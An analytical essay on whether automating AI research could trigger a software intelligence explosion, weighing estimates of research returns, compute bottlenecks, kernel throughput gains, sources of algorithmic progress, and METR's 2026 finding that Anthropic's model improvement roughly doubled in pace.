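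*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that as AI labour gets cheaper, the range of research tasks AI can do must also grow fast enough, or the tasks that only people can do will hold up the rest. The paper estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability. The estimated return for efficiency is the growth rate of AI's efficiency at fixed tasks divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for capability is 3.45, which suggests that efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

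Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Almost half the uncertainty came from one input, the rate of efficiency progress. The estimate of that rate is based mainly on how fast the price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions has fallen, after subtracting hardware improvements. Prices also fall when companies write faster kernels for running their models, so the estimate probably includes some gains that have a limit.

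Other published estimates are also near the threshold. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The last two come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used the number of published papers to represent research input. That count leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the shortcut connections in language models, which came from computer vision.

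A small difference in these estimates can have a large effect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Today's loop seems too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for it to do so, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They calculate about 9% for recent Claude models, using a reported productivity gain that they think is too high. They also think the figure is rising.

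### Whether compute limits the loop

These estimates mostly measure how much software improves when all research inputs grow. In a software-only loop, AI labour grows but the number of chips doesn't. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. If compute's influence on research matches its share of spending, then f is one third. That divides their estimates by three, to between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the loop fades.

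Forethought makes a much smaller correction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. If it cut the estimate by two thirds at that step and kept its other corrections, its final median would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller correction by arguing that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown with the supply of compute, so past growth in compute didn't let labs run more of these experiments, and it would matter less if compute stopped growing.

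Epoch AI has argued that the limit could be harder still. It used a standard economic formula, in which K is compute, L is research labour and both are 1 today:

research speed = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square-root rule, and unlimited labour gives unlimited speed even with fixed compute. If ρ is negative, fixed compute caps the speed at 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

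| ρ | Highest possible speed with today's compute |
| --- | --- |
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.4 | 6x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
| −0.1 | 1,024x |
| 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that at that value, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency rose tenfold.

A hard limit of this kind would make faster kernels more valuable. With abundant AI labour and a negative ρ, research speed is proportional to compute, so a 1.75x throughput gain raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.75 instead of 1.32, though still only once.

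Davidson answered Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists measured ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. Their data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. A ρ of −0.4 implies that even unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only sixfold. Davidson finds this implausible because such researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute wouldn't slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion much.

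The claim about implausibility rests on intuition and conversations with AI researchers. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, offers a way to examine that intuition. It compares an ordinary AI company of 4,000 employees with a slow one, which has 800 employees who think more slowly, and an automated one, which has the equivalent of 200,000 who think faster. If the slow company would make far less progress than the ordinary one, the automated one should make far more, unless there is something special about the amount of labour that companies have today. The number of employees falls by a factor of 5 but rises by a factor of 50 to allow for duplicated effort. With the exponents given for the two steps, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, each step changes useful labour about threefold.

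In the formula with a negative ρ, though, cutting labour by some factor slows research more than raising it by the same factor speeds research up. At ρ = −0.4, a tenth of the labour makes research 4.1 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 2.4 times faster. Someone can therefore accept that the slow company would do badly and still expect only a modest gain from automation.

Davidson also objects that research needs experiments, and compute is only a way to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both research inputs then grow as software improves, f is close to 1, and the case for a bottleneck is much weaker. The objection fails if useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs.

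*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute between compute and labour. It uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Measured with raw compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and any value above 1 means that one input can largely replace the other. The elasticity fell to about zero when the paper instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

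The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio would not matter, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

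Other evidence points both ways. Davidson argues that over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet algorithms kept improving. Muon also carried over from the NanoGPT speedrun to far larger models. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale tend to need the most compute to find and validate. Muon may be an exception.

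Davidson has estimated a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Tadepalli's 49% figure can't be used to judge the effect of compute bottlenecks, because his model leaves out experiment compute.

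### Which experiments a faster kernel helps

Buying more chips lets a lab run more experiments side by side. Faster kernels also shorten each experiment, which matters when one has to finish before the next can start. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some training steps must wait for earlier ones, so extra compute can't shorten training indefinitely. Chan and colleagues say the largest runs can take three months or more. At 1.75 times the throughput, a 90-day run would take 51 days.

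An accelerating loop would need repeated reductions in training time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* suggests that algorithmic gains could provide them, as efficiency improvements have for past experiments and training runs. In one version of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, training time must halve each time the pace of progress doubles, and each halving uses one doubling of software efficiency. If doubling the pace would otherwise have taken five doublings of efficiency, it now takes six. This added requirement hardly changes their results. A throughput gain of 1.75x could provide only about four fifths of one halving.

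Full-scale experiments benefit only if the lab doesn't increase their scale. Suppose a lab can do ten frontier-size runs a year. With 1.75 times the throughput, it can do 17 of the same size, or ten that are each 1.75 times as large. Competition pushes labs towards larger models, and when they scale up this way, they can do no more full-scale tests than before, and each test takes as long as it used to. Whitfill and Wu make the same point about algorithmic gains, which raise the effective compute of experiments and of the final run by the same proportion.

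Small experiments benefit more clearly, provided the faster kernel works for them. A kernel tuned for the current production model may be useless for a new attention mechanism, which needs its own. Agents that write kernels quickly could let researchers test unusual designs at a reasonable speed. Without a fast kernel, a promising method might look bad only because its code is slow.

Training is also only part of a research project. If researchers spend 40% of a project waiting for training runs, making those runs 1.75 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.21 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The rest of the time goes to planning, fixing bugs, collecting data and interpreting results. Agents may speed up those parts too, but large numbers of agents have to avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell suggests measuring how well they avoid this by giving groups of increasing size the same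 problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period.

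## How much software progress lies outside the bounded gains

A cap on throughput gains matters much less if most software progress comes from other sources. Software progress here means any fall in training cost that doesn't come from cheaper chips. Comparing the cost of training the same model several years apart gives one estimate of the share that comes from throughput gains.

### Why GPT-2 became cheaper to train

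Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, did this for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). Of the fall from $43,000–50,000 in 2019 to Karpathy's $672 in 2024, Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and about 3 to fewer FLOPs, thanks to better training text and fewer repeated passes through it. From the higher starting price, these two factors explain a fall to

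$50,000 / 10 / 3 ≈ $1,670

The actual cost was 2.5 times lower than that, or 2.1 times lower if the starting figure is $43,000. Gundlach estimates that better hardware use contributed roughly 2.25x. On a log scale, that is 42% of software progress (ln 2.25 divided by ln 6.75), so the capped share was large in this case.

Gundlach warns that two inputs, the prices and the number of passes through the text, could easily be off by a factor of four, which would put the throughput gain between nothing and 9x. OpenAI never published the number of passes, and other researchers' figures range from 12 to 100. Gundlach used 10, partly because 20 would imply that Karpathy used his chips less efficiently than OpenAI had in 2019, so the result depends partly on an input chosen to give a sensible answer.

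The hardware factor may also be too high. Gundlach's figure for the H100's speed, 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second, is twice the chip's peak in the 16-bit format Karpathy used. With the 16-bit peak, cheaper hardware explains only 5.5x, and the throughput gain rises to about 4x, which corresponds to utilization of about 11% in 2019 and 43% in 2024. By this calculation, throughput supplied slightly more than half of the software progress, but it can't contribute that much again, because a run at 43% utilization can speed up by at most 2.3x.

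A similar accounting for GPT-3 attributes a much smaller share of the gain to better use of the hardware. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, posted on the forum LessWrong, starts from a run that took 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips 14.8 days. Its author estimates, with much uncertainty, that OpenAI could now train a comparable model on an equivalent cluster in under an hour. By this estimate, the hardware requirement fell more than 400-fold and the FLOPs fell 170-fold, which leaves about 2.4x for better use of the hardware, or 14% of the total on a log scale. The throughput gain is about the same as in Gundlach's estimate for GPT-2, but the saving in FLOPs is far larger.

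Gundlach found that everything except FLOP savings contributed only about 1.1x in the NanoGPT speedrun. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, rates these other gains higher. According to Gundlach, Whitfill's initial work suggests they were substantial but still smaller than the FLOP savings.

Comparisons like these can miss a lot of throughput work. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes points out that if engineers' work only keeps utilization constant on newer chips, the company appears to have bought more compute without making any software progress. Gundlach adds that much of this work makes it possible to train larger models at all, which a comparison at fixed model size can't capture.

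### Why some methods gain more at scale

The rest of software progress comes from using fewer FLOPs. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. The central estimate implies a gain of about 22,000x over the period.

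Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving a normalization step ahead of the attention mechanism. The AdamW optimizer gave 1.67x over plain gradient descent, rotary embeddings gave 1.44x, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05x.

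The combined gain, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, was 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x. According to published estimates, improvements not tested here, such as better training text, multiply the total by less than 10. That leaves it below 100x, far short of 22,000x.

The explanation they propose is that a few inventions save more compute as models grow. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted the same formula to each:

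loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the Transformer's advantage, the number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match it:

advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9x at an easy loss target to 29x at a harder one. When the researchers removed four later improvements from the Transformer together, its exponent hardly changed (0.089), so those improvements give a roughly fixed gain at any size.

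The total efficiency gain since the LSTM is 3,360x when extrapolated to about 10²² FLOPs, the compute of large 2023 models. The original Transformer contributes 352x, and a better division of compute between model size and training text contributes another 3.7x. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the amount of text should grow as fast as model size. The older advice wastes little compute on small runs and much more on large ones. On a log scale, the Transformer and the better division of compute make up 88% of the total gain.

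The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the total is very sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or almost 36,000x, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000x estimate, makes this criticism in Epoch AI's analysis but still gives the explanation considerable weight. Whitfill has argued that the statistical assumptions behind Ho's own estimate could make progress look up to nine times too fast.

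If the explanation is right, much of the measured progress came from adding compute to existing methods. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same method. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers. No hardware limit caps these gains, but a lab with a fixed number of chips couldn't repeat them just by adding more AI researchers.

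### What small experiments can miss

Agents usually test ideas on small models, where they can't easily tell a scale-dependent method from a minor tweak. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the standard one at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, somewhat less compute than the three-minute speedrun record used. An agent that tests it only at that scale will discard it, even if its relative efficiency grows as quickly as the Transformer's did, which would make it 1.2 times as efficient as the standard one at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 40 times as efficient at 10²².

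Testing at several small sizes would reveal the trend. At 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same method would be 0.09 and 0.21 times as efficient as the standard one, and adding these two tests would take only 11% more compute than the single test alone. But trends measured on small models can mislead. OpenAI based its 2020 advice on such a trend, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in OpenAI's experiments.

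Some inventions are also useless until models are big enough. Ho suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the same approach became very important for models the size of GPT-4. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had earlier distinguished advances that help at every scale from ones that need a lot of compute in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

Some evidence suggests that inventing methods needs less compute than this implies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But counting innovations gives a minor tweak the same weight as the Transformer. If a couple of inventions supply most of the gain, the important quantity is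 the compute researchers need to recognize those few.

### How fast software is improving

In February 2026, Ho collected estimates of how fast software progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. The central estimates ranged from 3x to 20x a year, and one had an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. His best guess for all stages of training was 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Most of the data came from pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

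The newest experiment found much slower progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his coauthor J. Han took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text improved compute efficiency by 12x, and newer model recipes improved it by 3.7x. Together they improved it by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, well below the 44x product of the two separate gains.

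Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to show many scale-dependent gains. They also expect careful text selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

All these estimates count FLOPs, so they leave out throughput gains. For comparison, the table adds a hypothetical lab that raises utilization from 40% to 70% over three years, a 1.75-fold gain, while the FLOPs it needs fall at each estimated rate.

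| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving in FLOPs | Throughput's share of three years' software progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10x | 7% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 15% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1x | 20% |
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 29% |

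Throughput gains make up less than half of the total at every rate, even though this lab uses up all its practical headroom for them in three years. Capped gains as a whole make up a somewhat larger share, because part of the saving in FLOPs comes from tuning, which also has a limit.

### How far software could still improve

Forethought estimates that when AI can first do all AI research, training efficiency will still have room to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The first step in the estimate compares that AI's training with human learning. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOPs over a lifetime of learning. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOPs, and it matches a human expert while using the same compute to run, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought calls this a very toy calculation and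 widens the estimate for this step to between two and six orders of magnitude.

The second step estimates how much better than human learning a learning process could be:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
| --- | --- |
| More experience relative to the size of the brain | 10–100,000x |
| A larger share of time spent on relevant material | 3–10x |
| Better learning material | 3–300x |
| No biological constraints on the brain's design | 3–100x |
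| Extending the differences that make some people smarter | 3–10x |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30x |
| Better coordination than human language allows | 3–10x |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Forethought cut the 14 to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16.

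The authors say the second step involves a fair amount of guesswork. They single out the gains from removing biological constraints and from a better learning algorithm as hard to estimate. They add that the total is open to doubt because it is far larger than any past improvement. The biggest they cite is a 100-fold gain in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years.

The largest item in the table applies the 2022 formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to the brain, which has about 10¹⁴ connections and takes in perhaps 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. Taken literally, the formula implies that a brain with about 1/400,000 as many connections could do as well after eight times as much experience. That is hard to believe, and Forethought accepts that brains may follow a completely different rule. But removing this item lowers the bottom of the total range only from 6 to 5.

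The first step depends heavily on how much compute the training run is assumed to use. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assumed 10²⁹ FLOPs in an earlier Forethought note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, and arrived at 9 to 17 orders of magnitude. If 10²⁶ FLOPs turn out to be enough, the gap to human learning is only two orders of magnitude.

Even so, Forethought's limit is far higher than the limit on throughput. On a given chip and number format, a run at 40% utilization can gain at most 2.5x, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, while Forethought's lowest figure is about six orders of magnitude. Forethought's limit comes from a chain of guesses rather than a hardware specification, but it would have to be too high by more than five orders of magnitude to reverse the comparison.

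### Whether agents could get there

Progress towards a distant limit can still be slow. In Forethought's simulation, the returns start at a median of 1.2 and fall to zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating when they drop below 1, which happens a sixth of the way to the limit, or after a little less than two orders of magnitude if there are 11 to go. Forethought says returns could worsen much sooner if further gains need experiments too large for the available chips, or could stay high until the last order of magnitude.

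Ho doubts that researchers can easily find big improvements without more training compute, because they would probably have found them already. He allows that a large number of very capable AI researchers might find improvements that people haven't. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at roughly 15%.

Another objection is that agents may improve only what they can measure with few resources. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models run efficiently than with designing new architectures, because checking a new architecture takes far more resources. Agents could make rapid progress on benchmarks without finding, say, a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. Cunningham and colleagues add that an agent trying to raise its benchmark score might discover such a method.

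METR (2026) estimated agents' expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, which is the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. In preliminary runs published in July, the horizon was between $0 and $3,000. A further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, so agents were the better investment for about one such improvement at most. Prime Intellect's August runs with newer models produced much larger gains, but no fundamentally new method.

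Agents may be able to make substantial progress by improving the text used to train models. Better text was the largest source of gains in Patel and Han's experiment, and Ryan Greenblatt told them that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different text and comparing the results. Agents already improve training code by testing changes in the same way, though each test of text takes longer than timing a kernel. Filtering the same web pages will eventually stop producing gains, so further progress would require new sources of text. Patel and Han didn't test whether AI-written text could be one.

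## What AI companies have measured so far

Speedruns test agents on one small training script, so they can't show whether AI as a whole is improving faster. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up its own development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside AI companies. Some of that evidence came out in autumn 2026. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, while Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own research.

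### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

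The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's best scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

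The result depends on how the data are analyzed. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 may be lower either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Data from unreleased models make it much harder to argue that AI progress made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read that way. As Anthropic added newer models to the data, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) to 1.9.

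METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, so readers can't check most of the case for its conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are very unsure how to combine it.

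According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

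### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the early part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

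In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's models began improving faster because of large-scale reasoning training, rather than coding agents, and that OpenAI got the same benefit about a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's pace increased only once.

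This explanation has some independent support. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore accelerate progress without help from agents. METR's remarks about late 2025 are also compatible with this explanation. The disagreement is about the months since then, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the pace in those months to AI are redacted.

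Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers faster but gives it less of the credit. If each researcher can test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain on a log scale. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI labour a share of 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. To measure AI's contribution alone, a company would have to hold research compute fixed while its researchers used more AI, and no company has a commercial reason to do this.

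### Why large speed-ups on tasks give smaller ones overall

Agents have achieved much more than a doubling on individual tasks. Anthropic's system cards include a test in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, Opus 4.5 about 16 times in November 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

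If all of the 52x speedup came from higher throughput, the original code ran at less than 2% of the processor's limit, so it had far more room to improve than a large training run has. The test is good evidence that models have become better at optimizing code, but it provides little evidence about how much faster a company can train its next model.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the model's system card. Mythos Preview also scored well above the earlier trend on general capability. Anthropic did not treat these results as proof of faster research, and it credited the jump in capability to its human researchers rather than to help from AI.

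The amount of code that people and agents write is another poor guide to research speed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this still implies a large gain in researchers' effective output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models Kwa tried put the gain from coding agents alone above 2x. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree, and that is a strong assumption, since agents can easily write more lines than a task needs.

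Staff surveys give higher figures. In the spring, Anthropic's employees reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with low confidence, that the real gain was probably about 1.55x. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's survey showed little about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR added that its own past research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

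Even a correct figure for how much AI speeds up researchers' labour needs two adjustments to give a figure for AI progress. First, researchers need compute to test their ideas, so software progress speeds up by less than their labour does. Second, software is only one source of AI progress, since companies also train on more chips each year. For the first adjustment, the table assumes the square-root rule, with experiment compute fixed. For the second, it assumes that software and growing training compute each contributed half of progress before AI began to help.

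| Estimate | Speed-up of research labour | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of all progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| Kwa's lower bound | 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, spring 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Needed for a doubling | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12 | 3.46 | 2.23 |

Working backwards through the same steps, Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress would have required researchers to work about four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models, but those reports have the same weaknesses as the surveys METR criticized. And if Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with AI labour, a doubling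 requires a labour gain much smaller than nine-fold, and only three-fold if both inputs grew equally.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated research and development from end to end, and that people remained involved even though AI was automating some components of the work. According to the news site Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reported that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

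A month later, by contrast, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covered the interview on 29 November. Kavukcuoglu used the term broadly, for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. Lambert had named human control of computing budgets as one of the frictions that would slow automated research, so this is a real change, though its importance depends heavily on the size of the agents' share.

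The two statements can both be true. AI assistance could supply much of the growth in research input that steady progress requires, and so be a major factor in DeepMind's gains, while the index stayed on the same trend. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or the executive's interview remark may have been less carefully worded than the safety report.

It's harder to explain why Anthropic would have doubled its pace while DeepMind, with similar tools, did not. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research. Or nostalgebraist may be right that Anthropic sped up by adopting a method its competitors had adopted earlier. The two companies also use different indices, and METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, so part of the difference could come from measurement.

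### How much could come from efficiency work

METR saw internal measurements of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each. Data like these could help show how much of the acceleration came from faster kernels and better settings, and how much from new methods. Without such data, outsiders can only calculate the most that throughput gains could have contributed.

Suppose a company's training compute normally grows fourfold a year and its software efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 12. If benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, progress at 1.9 times the normal pace means growth by a factor of 12^1.9, or about 112, which is 9.4 times the normal 12. At 1.4 times the normal pace, growth is only 2.7 times the normal factor. The next table shows how much of this extra growth a company could get by raising utilization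 within the year, if it had made no throughput gains in earlier years.

| Change in utilization | Throughput gain | Share of extra progress at 1.9x | Share of extra progress at 1.4x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 50% | 1.25 | 10% | 22% |
| 40% to 70% | 1.75 | 25% | 56% |
| 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 41% | 92% |

Throughput gains can explain only a minority of the acceleration if METR's main estimate is right, but one very good year of kernel work could explain more than half of it if the 1.4 figure is closer. The shares would be smaller if METR counted training compute as FLOPs performed, because higher utilization would then count as extra compute, and METR is confident that extra compute doesn't explain the change. They could also be larger, because the table leaves out the extra experiments that faster training makes possible.

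A year of data can't distinguish a lasting change in the trend from a burst of throughput work, but the difference would become clearer with time. A burst would raise the pace for a year or so and then fade. Three years at 1.9 times the old pace would require an extra factor of about 800, far more than utilization could supply. Later data may be harder to interpret, though. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

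Gains from tuning and gains from new methods are even harder to separate from outside the company. After a company adopts a new method such as reasoning training, it spends months finding good settings and writing fast code to run it. Agents may do most of that later work, and a benchmark index shows only the combined result. METR could be right that AI causes most of the current acceleration even if people supplied the method that made it possible.

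### What forecasters concluded

METR's report surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the most aggressive forecast among them was a 50% chance that it would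 arrive before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

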